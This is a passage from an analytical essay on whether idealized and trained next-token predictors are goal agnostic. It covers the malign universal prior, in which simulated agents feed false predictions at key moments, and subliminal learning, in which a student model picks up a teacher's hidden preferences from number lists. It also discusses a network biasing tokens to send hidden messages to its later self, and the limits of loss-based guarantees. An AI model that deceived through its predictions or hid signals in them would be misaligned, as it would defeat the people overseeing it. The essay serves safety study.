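In the case of the tied bank, suppose that half the possible predictors would publish a low forecast and half a high one. The minimally collapsed forecast is then 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.50. Publishing 0.50 worries the depositors, and the true probability becomes 0.95. The condition stops the predictor from choosing the outcome it prefers, but the forecast is no longer calibrated, as the first premise requires. It seems that an ideal predictor can't always meet both the condition and the premise when its forecast affects the outcome in this way.

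porby mentions another weakness. All the possible predictors might reason their way to the same harmful choice without communicating, in which case not knowing which of them is making the forecast wouldn't help. porby sets this aside for the purposes of the ideal and recommends that anyone building a real system constrain such predictions in some other way.

The *FAQ* replies more practically that even a short prompt contains a lot of information, so a prediction about the predictor's own output is rarely free to be anything. In an informal test of this kind with ChatGPT, eight runs gave "mirror" three times, "consistency" twice, and "reflection", "convergence" and "unity" once each. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates a narrow range of answers to a question that left several open. porby also points out that a predictor would have to break ties consistently in the same direction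 to pursue anything through them. If it broke them haphazardly, it would cause some bank runs without preferring them.

### Agents inside the simplest hypotheses

A Bayesian mixture raises the problem Finnveden was responding to, that some programs in the universal prior may contain agents. This prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the prior's predictions would be "malign".

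His argument starts from the observation that a very short program can simulate a very large universe. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose few simple rules produce rich behaviour. Intelligent beings might evolve in some of these universes and work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions. As quoted in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, Christiano describes them as looking for the places where they would have the most influence. They arrange for their own universe to output exactly the data that people in one of those places will see, so their program predicts this data perfectly and keeps its weight. At an important moment, they output something false that serves their interests.

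The honest hypothesis is a program that simulates our physics and reads off the right data, say from one particular camera on Earth. Specifying the camera takes extra bits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honest program is 1,010 bits long and the agents' program is 1,000. Both predict perfectly for years, so the agents' program keeps 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the honest one. When the two programs first disagree, the mixture assigns 99.9% probability to the agents' answer. If that answer is false, the mixture loses about 10 bits and discards their program. This is consistent with the usual bound on a mixture's total loss, which here allows up to 1,010 bits more than the honest program's loss and doesn't limit when the losses occur.

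Christiano retold the story in more detail in the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. A critic objected that the agents can't know how their universe's program produces its output. If there are, for example, 80 instructions with three options each, the agents have no basis for choosing among the 3⁸⁰ possibilities, so intelligence doesn't help. Christiano answered that most of these possibilities produce garbage, which the agents can ignore, and that they can influence many of the others at once by building enormous structures or running experiments at unprecedented energies. A camera on Earth, by contrast, records its data in an arbitrary spot that no simple program would read. His answer seems fairly strong as a comparison between the two kinds of program, but nobody in the exchange counts the bits.

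*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no program can compute the universal prior, so the agents can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but practical methods tend to penalize slow programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe is very slow. A commenter replied that one can influence a process without simulating it, just as an expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government will choose whom to trust without building a copy of the government. The post's author wasn't persuaded, and suspected that assuming the agents have no computational limits changes the answer completely. If so, the malign prior argument would apply to an ideal that has little to do with anything people could run.

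Another reply is that the prior is correct. If most of the evidence-weighted possibilities are ones in which someone is simulating us, then perhaps we should expect interference too. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* attributes its author's earlier scepticism to this intuition and reports a partial change of mind. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* claims that a more general argument works without the universal prior.

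Finnveden replies that a predictor with the correct probabilities has no false answers to give. This answers the objection for the exact ideal, provided that "correct" has a definite meaning in the context at hand. He expects trouble if it means whatever most often follows the training data across all possible worlds, simulations included. He is more optimistic if it means what follows on Earth, assuming that we are not in a simulation. A commenter thought that an AI built to make this assumption would be defective, since nobody can tell from the inside whether it is true. Finnveden answered that one should choose the definition that is most useful for designing safe systems. That is a reasonable way to choose a target, but minimizing the loss on existing data doesn't determine which definition to use.

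### When the ideal is goal agnostic

The ideal predictor meets porby's definition if the following hold:

1. Correct probabilities exist in every context where people will use the predictor, and its output equals them. Minimizing the loss guarantees this only on the support. A Bayesian mixture satisfies it only where the data have settled the disagreements between its hypotheses.
2. The output doesn't affect the outcomes it predicts. Where it does, an accurate output must exist, the predictor must give one, and whatever selects among several must not favour any state of the world.
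3. No preference about the outside world runs through all of the data.
4. A random sample of the data has a negligible chance of being the work of a dangerous optimizer that would resist correction.

If the first two conditions hold, the predictor adds no goal to those already in the data. The other two conditions are then both necessary and sufficient, because an exact predictor reproduces any aims its sources share and generates dangerous optimizers as often as they occur in the data.

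## How much a low loss says about a network's behaviour

If a trained network's expected loss is close to the lowest possible, its probabilities must be close to the true ones on average, so its common behaviour should be much like the ideal predictor's. But porby's definition also concerns very rare behaviour, and a low average loss is only weak evidence about rare cases.

### Two limits

Excess loss is the network's divergence from the data, averaged over contexts. By Pinsker's inequality, if the total divergence over a text is D, the network's probability for any event differs from the true one by at most √(D/2). At D = 0.001 this is 2.2 percentage points, which is small compared with the probability of a common event.

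Now suppose that a network matches the ideal predictor everywhere except in one context in a billion, where its divergence is 10 nats. That is an enormous error. If the ideal predictor is almost certain of a token there, the network gives it a probability of about e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000. But the excess loss is only the frequency times the divergence:

10⁻⁹ × 10 = 0.00000001 nats per token

A test set of 100 million tokens has a 90% chance of containing no such context, but a service that generated 100 billion tokens a day, in contexts like those of the training text, would encounter one about 100 times a day. Such contexts might also be far more common in use than in training. If they made up one context in a thousand, the same fault would add 0.01 nats per token to the loss, a million times as much as it adds on the training text.

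The second limit concerns events that never occur in the data. Suppose a model generates some forbidden kind of text with probability ε. Under the model, the texts that do occur in the data then have a total probability of at most 1 − ε. Write P for the probability of a text in the data and q for its probability under the model, and sum over the texts that occur. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so

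−D = Σ P ln(q/P) ≤ ln Σ q ≤ ln(1 − ε)

Rearranging gives ε ≤ 1 − e⁻ᴰ. A model can reach this limit by producing the forbidden text with probability ε and imitating the data perfectly the rest of the time.

At D = 0.001 the limit is 0.1%. But D is the sum of the divergences of every token in the text, so a 1,000-token text at 0.001 nats per token has D = 1, which raises the limit to 63%. The limit is about as loose for events that are merely rare. At D = 0.001, the network could still produce something in about 0.1% of texts that really happens in one text in a million.

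### What a measured loss can certify

Both calculations are worst cases because they assume that a single fault causes all the excess loss. The loss limits the total error but does not determine where it occurs. In a real network, most of the excess loss presumably comes from ordinary errors, such as slightly wrong probabilities for a comma and a full stop. A standard output layer never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so every network generates forbidden texts with some tiny probability, but most of these texts are probably gibberish.

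Nobody can measure a large language model's excess loss directly, either, because the entropy of natural text is unknown. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* only estimates that entropy, by extrapolating a fitted curve, and an error of 0.001 nats in the estimate would be about 100,000 times the excess loss from the one-in-a-billion fault. Random variation in the test set also limits precision. If the loss per token has a standard deviation of 2 nats (an invented but plausible figure), measuring the average loss to within 10⁻⁸ nats takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ tokens.

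In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on artificial languages generated from random grammars, for which they could calculate the entropy and therefore the minimum possible loss. One transformer came within 0.008 nats of that minimum. This is an excellent fit, but the excess loss is still 800,000 times that of the network with the rare fault.

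porby's standard for "negligible", the chance of guessing a text from its SHA-256 hash, is far stricter. The chance that a random text has a given 256-bit hash is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. For a bound on the loss to certify a probability that small, the total divergence over the text would have to be below about 10⁻⁷⁷ nats. No measurement will ever show that. A network may still meet porby's condition, but the evidence would have to come from how training works.

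### Contexts outside the training distribution

A context is off the support if the source of the data could never have produced it, and the loss doesn't depend on the network's output in such contexts. The island in the weather log is one example. Another might be a log from a device that nobody had invented when the developers collected the text. Generation can also take the network off the support, because one badly wrong token creates a context that no writer would have produced. A prompt isn't off the support just because it is new. Almost every long passage is new, and the loss on held-out text measures how well the network handles new passages of the usual kind.

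The *FAQ* accepts that some weights would make a predictor express unconditional goals far from its training data, but porby thinks predictive training is very unlikely to find them. Nothing in training rewards consistency that far out, so porby expects "ever more chaotic noise" as inputs get further from the data. Stronger predictors may extrapolate sensibly over a larger region. Near the edge of that region, the network may behave like an agent on isolated groups of inputs, but porby sees no reason for its goals to match from one group to another unless a deceptive learned optimizer controlled them all.

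If porby is right, a network's errors on unfamiliar inputs should look fairly random, and its behaviour in one unfamiliar context should be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. The tiny network trained on the weather log casts doubt on the second expectation. Reports from the hills lowered its probability of rain on the island, because both predictions used the same weight. Large networks also use the same weights in different contexts, so researchers can check whether something similar happens in them.

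### Networks that agree on the test and disagree elsewhere

The classic experiments, from 2019 and 2020, used networks that are small by current standards. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started with BERT, an early language model trained to fill in masked words. They trained 100 copies further on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The copies shared the same initial BERT weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small output layer.

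On new MNLI examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on sentence pairs designed to catch a shortcut. In MNLI, a second sentence that uses only words from the first usually follows from it, but "the lawyer visited the doctor" does not follow from "the doctor visited the lawyer". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

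Random guessing would have scored 50%. A score near zero means that a network applied the shortcut almost every time, so its errors were systematic rather than random. porby's first expectation therefore fails here, but this is a mild test. The sentences are ordinary English and not very far from the training data, whereas porby was describing what happens far from that data.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 networks. They found that the copies that relied on the shortcut and those that used grammar lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, so moving the weights from one group to the other means passing through a region of higher loss. Chance events early in training could therefore decide which rule a network ends up with, and further training might not change it.

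D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in many other systems. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In one experiment, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on distorted ones.

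Their medical example comes close to a context that has zero probability in the training distribution. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs from several types of camera, then tested them on a type that was missing from the training data. Calibration curves compare predicted risks with actual rates of disease. Two of the networks had nearly identical curves on every familiar camera type but clearly different curves on the new one.

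The same study has evidence on porby's second expectation. The researchers trained BERT five times from different random starting weights, then trained each version 20 separate times on a task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 networks had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed much more in how far they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a network's gender associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and it was almost unrelated to accuracy.

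In a related task, the networks rated how similar two sentences were. The largest single pattern in their disagreements corresponded, at its extremes, to gender stereotypes. Some networks treated both "man" and "nurse" and "woman" and "mechanic" as almost contradictory, while others treated neither pair that way. So a network's behaviour with one job did help to predict its behaviour with another. This shows that a network can have a tendency across many contexts that its test score doesn't reveal, although this one is a mild verbal bias and nothing like a goal.

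Some of the variation between runs in these experiments may come from the small size of the test sets, though chance could hardly explain a range from 0% to 66%. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on one task and measured a standard deviation in test error of 0.80 points. It estimated that only 0.21 points of this reflected real differences between the networks. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so the differences were mostly real. D'Amour and colleagues checked for the same problem in a classifier of skin conditions and found that chance could explain most of the variation they saw between skin types.

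The other problem is that most of these networks were classifiers with equal accuracy, and two classifiers with the same accuracy can have different losses. D'Amour and colleagues did test their five versions of BERT for stereotypes after pretraining alone, and the overall scores spanned 3.35 points. This was a wider range than that of the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, architecture and training data.

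### Equal loss, different internal workings

Liu and colleagues compared networks whose losses were almost equal and close to a known minimum. Their main test language came from a random grammar with an entropy of 3.196 nats per masked token. They trained one transformer with 235 million weights in the usual way, and a second with an extra objective designed to make its internal representations less useful without raising its loss. They also evaluated an idealized "lookup table", which represents each context by the exact probabilities of the missing token and therefore has the lowest possible loss.

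They compared the three by training a simple linear classifier on each one's internal representations to identify parts of a sentence's hidden grammatical structure.

| Predictor | Loss | Excess loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 3.204 | 0.008 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Trained with the extra objective | 3.206 | 0.010 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 0 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

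The exact ideal predictor does worst because a linear classifier can't extract the structure of the sentence from its probabilities, even though they are perfect. The normally trained network has slightly worse probabilities but much more useful representations.

The result is old and concerns the prediction of masked words rather than next tokens. The networks made nearly the same predictions and clearly differed only in their internal representations, so the result doesn't show that networks with equal loss behave differently. But developers rarely use a base model without training it further, and the same training may affect two networks differently if their representations differ, even if their predictions are equal.

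In the *FAQ*, porby imagines a network that passes each input to a simulated fantasy world, where a hero completes a quest lasting several years and sends back a scroll with 50,257 probabilities on it. If the probabilities are right, the network's loss is as low as any other predictor's. porby argues that ordinary language models have too little room between input and output for such a simulation, and that training tends to remove whatever doesn't help prediction. These reasons are about the architecture and the optimizer, so porby in effect concedes that the loss alone wouldn't rule out such a network.

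Liu and colleagues also explain why ordinary training found the more useful solution. Text is unpredictable, so the loss isn't zero even at the minimum, and each batch of examples still moves the weights. They prove that, when the steps are small and the minimizers form a smooth surface, these movements carry the weights along the surface towards flatter regions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. The normally trained network was flatter than the other one, with a curvature of 8.0 on their measure compared with 19.3.

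Another proof concerns a prediction task on strings of brackets. One zero-loss solution counts opening and closing brackets, while others in effect memorize the answers using random features. The counting solution is the flattest, and with a retrained output layer it almost certainly gives correct counts even for unbalanced strings, which never occur in the training data. So inductive bias can lead to sensible behaviour outside the training distribution as well as to shortcuts. But the proof covers a one-layer network and a toy language, and it would take much more to show that flat solutions lack goals.

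### Preferences learned from unrelated numbers

More recent research gives a stronger reason to doubt that contexts are independent. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a language model acquires a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard replies that contain anything other than numbers and separators. They then train a "student" model on the remaining lists and ask it to name its favourite animal. The answer is often "cat", even though the student was never given the teacher's instructions and the lists contain only numbers.

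#### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. A short version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose the teacher has moved a small distance δ from the shared weights. Let J(x) be the matrix that describes how the outputs for a text x respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J(x)δ. If the student takes a small gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

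Δ = η J(x)ᵀJ(x)δ

Multiplying this by the teacher's own movement gives

Δ · δ = η |J(x)δ|² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever x is about. If the teacher's movement was one gradient step towards a preference for cats, the student's step also strengthens that preference in the student, or at least does not weaken it. (The same argument works for cross-entropy, with slightly longer algebra.) If the student had started from different weights, it would have a different J, and the product could be negative.

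The theorem covers one small step and doesn't give the size of the effect. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) makes a similar calculation and notes that transfer can vanish if the weights that matter for the training inputs barely overlap with those that matter for the trait.

#### How far the effect extends

Researchers disagree about whether shared starting weights are necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they are, because networks with different starting weights will not connect the same quirks in the numbers to the same traits. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model got better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

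Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer between different models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Their study matters here because they used base models, mostly from the Pythia family of small open models. They trained many students on numbers from teachers that favoured some animal, and control students on numbers from the unmodified base model. The table gives the share of students that assigned the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase among those students.

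| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The last column leaves out the students that showed no clear effect, so it overstates the typical result. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models also often came after long training that made the students worse at modelling language. On the number data, shared starting weights aren't strictly necessary, but the effect is usually much weaker without them. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its numbers, using the same model as teacher and student gave no consistent advantage.

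Part of the signal may be as simple as how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the lists with random ones that matched only those frequencies. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the signal probably takes different forms in different models.

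Nief and colleagues think the phenomenon is fragile. They attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, because the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of their smallest Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the full explanation. Nief and colleagues also found that the trait depends heavily on context. One student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when the opening instructions matched those in its training, and in 12.9% when there were none.

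#### What this means for off-support behaviour

Subliminal learning has mixed implications for porby's argument. It shows that training a base model to predict one kind of text can push its answers about something else in a consistent direction. The number lists contain no questions about animals, so the loss on them doesn't measure those answers. But the dependence on opening instructions suggests that the new preference is conditional, as porby expects traits in a predictor to be. Expressing a fondness for wolves in answers to questions is also very different from planning to bring about more wolves.

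The student's preference for cats seems to come mostly from the weights it shares with the teacher. One could argue instead that the student is predicting correctly, because an ideal predictor that worked out from the numbers that their writer loves cats should expect that writer to say "cat". However, a model from another family could draw the same inference from the same numbers, and with number data it usually does so weakly or not at all.

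### Proposals for a stronger guarantee

Two proposals try to establish more about a network's behaviour than an average loss can. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, makes the first, a non-agentic system called Scientist AI. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero the same year to develop it. The system would generate theories that explain the data and answer questions by weighing those theories by Bayes' rule. The Bayesian answer is the optimum of the training objective, so more computing power should bring the system closer to that answer.

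This has an advantage over ordinary prediction because, given a prior, the Bayesian answer is defined even where there are no data. Developers could in principle train the network on questions about the island in the weather log, where next-token training offers no target. But the target depends on the prior. In the earlier example, the mixture settled at 0.60 for the island under one prior and at 0.70 under another. More computing power would only bring the network closer to the number its designers' prior implied.

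We also can't infer from convergence in the limit how far a given network still is from the Bayesian answer, or in which contexts it differs. If training minimizes an average error over sampled questions, both calculations at the start of this section still apply, with the Bayesian answer in place of the true distribution. A network could be very close on average and badly wrong on one question in a billion. More computing power would make such faults smaller or rarer if training does approach the optimum, but we couldn't conclude from this that a particular fault had gone.

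In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda describe a learner that imitates a demonstrator and asks for help when it is unsure. The learner keeps a list of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action a cautiously low probability. The remaining probability is the chance that it hands control back to the demonstrator. The paper proves that requests for help become rare, and that events that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator.

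A simplified version using the weather log shows why this is stronger than a low average loss. Suppose the learner imitates the observer who writes "wet" or "dry". It gives each word the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and queries the observer with the remaining probability. On the coast, the two main hypotheses both assign 0.8 to "wet" and 0.2 to "dry", so nothing remains and the learner never queries. On the island, one hypothesis assigns 0.8 to "wet" and 0.2 to "dry", while the other assigns 0.4 and 0.6. The learner therefore gives "wet" 0.4 and "dry" 0.2, and queries the observer with probability 0.4.

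If the true hypothesis is on the list, the learner never gives any output more than its true probability p. If it asks for help with probability h, the demonstrator adds hp, so the combined probability is at most (1 + h)p. Over a whole text, the (1 + h) factors multiply. If the values of h add up to 5, the product is at most e⁵, or about 148. An event with a true probability of 10⁻¹² then has a probability below 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and an event the demonstrator would never cause has probability zero. A bound on the average loss could allow the same event a probability of 63%.

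The weak point is the list of hypotheses the learner considers. The true hypothesis has to be on it and has to stay plausible, but bad luck in the data can make the truth look unlikely for a while. The chance that its weight ever falls to a fraction α of its starting value is at most α, and this has to be added to the bound. Meeting porby's standard would therefore mean keeping hypotheses whose weights have fallen to around 10⁻⁷⁷ of their starting values. With a longer list, the hypotheses disagree more often, so the learner has to ask more often.

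A trained language model doesn't come with a list of hypotheses either. The obvious substitute is a group of networks trained with different random seeds, with a rule to ask for help whenever they disagree. Of the 9,815 ordinary examples that McCoy and colleagues used, all 100 copies of BERT were right on 6,526 and all were wrong on 526. A group of these copies would have asked for help on 28% of the examples and been wrong on about 7% of those it answered, though some of these apparent errors are probably mistakes in the dataset's labels.

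## Whether gradient descent trains goals out of a predictor

A low loss reveals little about rare behaviour, so porby's case for trained networks depends on how gradient descent reaches that loss. The *FAQ* argues that an unintended goal would make some of the network's predictions worse as soon as it began to form, and that training would then weaken it. Varied data give the goal many chances to cause errors, and next-token training scores every prediction, so each error adds to the loss.

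### Chess and antichess

porby's illustration is a predictor trained on the games of two players. One plays chess, and the other plays antichess, a variant in which players try to lose all their pieces. If the antichess player's taste for losing pieces leaks into the predictions for a chess game, those predictions get worse and the next update weakens the leak. When the predictor gets an antichess move right, the update strengthens the same taste, but only for antichess. Each player's preferences gradually become conditional on the game.

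A model with two weights shows how this works. Suppose that every position offers a choice between keeping a piece and giving it away, and that the chess player keeps it 90% of the time and the antichess player 10%. (These numbers, like the rest of the example, are invented.) The model's probability of "keep" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + cx))

where x is 1 in chess and −1 in antichess. The shared weight s favours keeping pieces in every game, so it stands for an unconditional preference. The context weight c favours keeping them in chess and losing them in antichess. The loss is lowest when s + c = ln 9, or about 2.2, and s − c = −2.2. The only solution is s = 0 and c = 2.2.

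If each game supplies half the data, the gradients are

∂L/∂s = ½(p_chess − 0.9) + ½(p_antichess − 0.1)

∂L/∂c = ½(p_chess − 0.9) − ½(p_antichess − 0.1)

Suppose the model starts with a strong general preference for keeping pieces, with s = 2 and c = 0. Its probability of "keep" is 0.88 in both games, which is nearly right for chess but far too high for antichess. The gradient for s is 0.38 and the gradient for c is −0.40, so the first update lowers s and raises c. The table shows gradient descent from this starting point with a step size of 1.

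| Step | s | c | "Keep" in chess | "Keep" in antichess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 2.07 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Limit | 0 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The general preference disappears, as porby predicts. It disappears even in a third game that the model treats as neither chess nor antichess (x = 0), where the final model gives "keep" a probability of 0.5.

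### Rare games, hidden games and new games

The correction is much slower if antichess makes up only 1% of the data. The excess loss from the general preference then starts at 0.018 nats, compared with 0.80 when the games are equally common. After 20 steps, s is 1.94 and the model still keeps the piece in antichess with probability 0.84. That probability takes about 500 steps to fall below 0.2, compared with 10 when the games are equally common. If one game in a million were antichess, it would take about 5 million steps.

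The endpoint is the same in each case, but real training stops after a finite number of steps. Large networks are also trained with different optimizers and have many more weights, so these step counts don't carry over to them. But a context still contributes to the gradient in proportion to how often it occurs. porby says the chance of an unconditional preference arising step by step within the training distribution is "effectively zero", because a trillion very different agents have no values in common. Judging by the toy model, a less reassuring measure is how much of the data contradicts the preference and how badly.

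Now suppose the records don't identify the game, so the model can't use c. The best it can do is match the overall frequency of "keep". With 1% antichess this is 0.892, which gives s = 2.11. At that point the errors in the two games cancel and the gradient is zero, so further training leaves the model playing antichess like a chess player. porby expects stronger predictors to distinguish more and subtler conditions. This seems right wherever the text contains clues, and a long game record contains plenty. It is less reassuring for a small network, or for a distinction that rarely affects the next token.

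Gradient descent alone does not remove weights that only matter in new contexts. Suppose a weight u takes effect only when a record carries a tournament label that never appears in the training data. Like the island's weight in the weather log, u gets no gradient. If u started at 3, the label would raise the probability of "keep" in antichess from 0.10 to 0.69. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would gradually remove u, but this would be due to the optimizer and not the variety of the data.

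#### A preference that survives perfect prediction

Training can also leave part of a preference in place when the data contradict it directly. Suppose c is replaced with two weights, a and b, so that the score is s + a in chess and s + b in antichess. The model then has three weights but only two targets, so infinitely many settings fit exactly. Gradient descent starting from s = 2 and a = b = 0 ends at s = 0.67, a = 1.53 and b = −2.86. The model's predictions in both games are then perfect, but a third of the general preference remains. In a third game, where neither a nor b applies, the model would keep the piece with probability 0.66.

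This happens because each update changes s by the sum of the changes to a and b, so s − a − b stays at its starting value of 2. Training stops once the errors are gone, and s doesn't have to reach 0 for that, because a and b cancel whatever is left of it. The mix of games in the data affects the speed of training but not this endpoint. A model that started with all its weights at zero would end with s = 0.

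The three-weight example shows that training on outputs doesn't necessarily remove an internal feature that leaves them unchanged, although a number in such a small model is hardly a goal. porby's point that ordinary language models have little room for anything irrelevant is plausible for mechanisms that take up a lot of capacity. But it is a weaker argument than the one about leaks because it relies on competition for space rather than on errors that the training loss measures.

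### Why immediate scoring matters

porby compares next-token training with two ways of training a simulated two-legged robot to walk. In one, the robot gets 100 points if it travels a certain distance at some point in the episode and nothing otherwise. It might flop along like a fish, or exploit a bug in the simulator that launches it sideways at Mach 7. In the other, every action earns partial rewards for matching recorded human movement, saving energy, limiting forces and making progress. The second robot will probably walk in a recognizably human way, because the rewards say much more about *how* it should move.

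Next-token training is at the detailed end of this range. An episode of 1,000 actions might produce a single reward, but a text of 1,000 tokens produces 1,000 scores, each with a gradient for every token in the vocabulary. porby doesn't think the loss formula itself is special, since one could design a reinforcement learning reward that produced similar gradients. The *FAQ* also warns that some training that could reasonably be called "predictive" leaves a network far more freedom. A commenter on *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* gave the example of GFlowNets, generative models whose developers typically score complete sequences. porby agreed that next-token loss isn't unique, but worried that pushing other kinds of predictor far enough might select for instrumental behaviour.

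However, the number of scores can be misleading. Two networks that give the same probabilities on every training token satisfy all the constraints equally well, however many constraints there are. In the model with three weights, ten times as many games would still have left s at 0.67.

#### Biasing a word to help a later one

The *FAQ* also considers a network that has learned to *want* good predictions. Such a network might try to improve its later predictions by shifting probability towards a nearly-as-good token that carries a hidden message to its later self. porby argues that the shift would raise the loss immediately and that nothing later in the sequence would compensate for it, so gradient descent would discourage it.

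In the earlier story, the next word is certain after "and" but has two equally likely options after "but". If the network gives "and" a probability of 0.65 instead of the correct 0.60, gradient descent lowers the score for "and" in proportion to the 0.05 error. The training text is fixed whatever the network predicts, so the loss on the following word doesn't push that score back up, and a message hidden in the predictions would never reach the network's later inputs.

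Now change one thing, and let the story continue from the word that the network itself picks. If q is its probability for "and", its expected loss over both words is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q) + (1 − q) ln 2

This is lowest at q = 0.735. The loss formula is the same and the scoring is just as immediate, but overstating the chance of "and" now pays. The fixed text therefore does most of the work in porby's argument, and dense scoring matters less. (An optimizer would still have to take account of how q affects the later text, which ordinary gradient descent wouldn't do if it simply treated the chosen word as given.)

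### Computing ahead for later tokens

porby's claim that no helpful signal comes from later in the sequence is true of the network's outputs but not of its internal states. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, the network builds up a set of internal numbers at each token. Through a mechanism called attention, it can read the numbers from earlier tokens while it works on a later one. If different numbers at token 5 would have improved the prediction at token 9, the gradient from token 9 flows back and changes how the network computes at token 5.

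Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient as a double sum,

∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

where ℓⱼ is the loss at position j and θᵢ stands for the weights as the network uses them at position i. The terms with j greater than i are the signal from later tokens. They might lead a network to compute things that are useless now but useful later, which the paper calls pre-caching. Alternatively, whatever helps with the current token might happen to help later too, like a trail of breadcrumbs. To tell these apart, the researchers trained "myopic" models, for which they deleted the later terms. A myopic model can still read its earlier internal states, but training never shapes those states for later use.

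The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. The model reads a series of random numbers, and at each position the target is usually the current number. With probability p, the target is instead calculated by multiplying each of the previous ten numbers by ten, taking the sine of each result, and adding the sines together. A small network can calculate this sum much more easily if it works out each sine when the number first appears. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to do so, even at p = 0.01, where there is a 90% chance that a given sine will never be needed. Their loss, divided by p, was 0.096 or less at every value of p tested. The myopic models scored between 0.97 and 1.26 on the same measure, not much better than always answering zero, which scores 1.26.

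#### The cost to the current token

On real text the effect was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on passages of 64 tokens.

| Model | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Current token only, reading the ordinary model's earlier states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Removing the signal from later tokens raises the loss by 0.12 nats, much less than removing access to earlier tokens altogether. So at this scale the breadcrumbs explanation accounts for most of what happens.

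The network in the third row is the most relevant to porby's argument. It doesn't prepare for later tokens, because a separate frozen model supplies the earlier states, and it predicts the current token slightly better than an ordinarily trained network does. So ordinary training seems to trade about 0.02 nats of extra loss on the current token for better predictions of later ones. The *FAQ*'s claim that gradients won't favour this kind of trade is therefore wrong as a general statement about transformers.

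The narrower claim about bias still holds. The network has limited computation at each token, and preparing for later tokens uses some of it, so the network trades accuracy on the current token for accuracy on later ones. The resulting errors needn't favour any particular word, and they can't make the fixed text easier to predict. An ideal predictor has no such limit and never faces this trade, which is a real but fairly harmless difference between it and the trained network.

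The gap between ordinary and myopic training may grow with scale. When Wu and colleagues further trained Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights, the gap was larger for the bigger models. The models had already been trained in the ordinary way, so part of the gap may reflect the difficulty of switching to myopic training.

#### Features that the next token doesn't need

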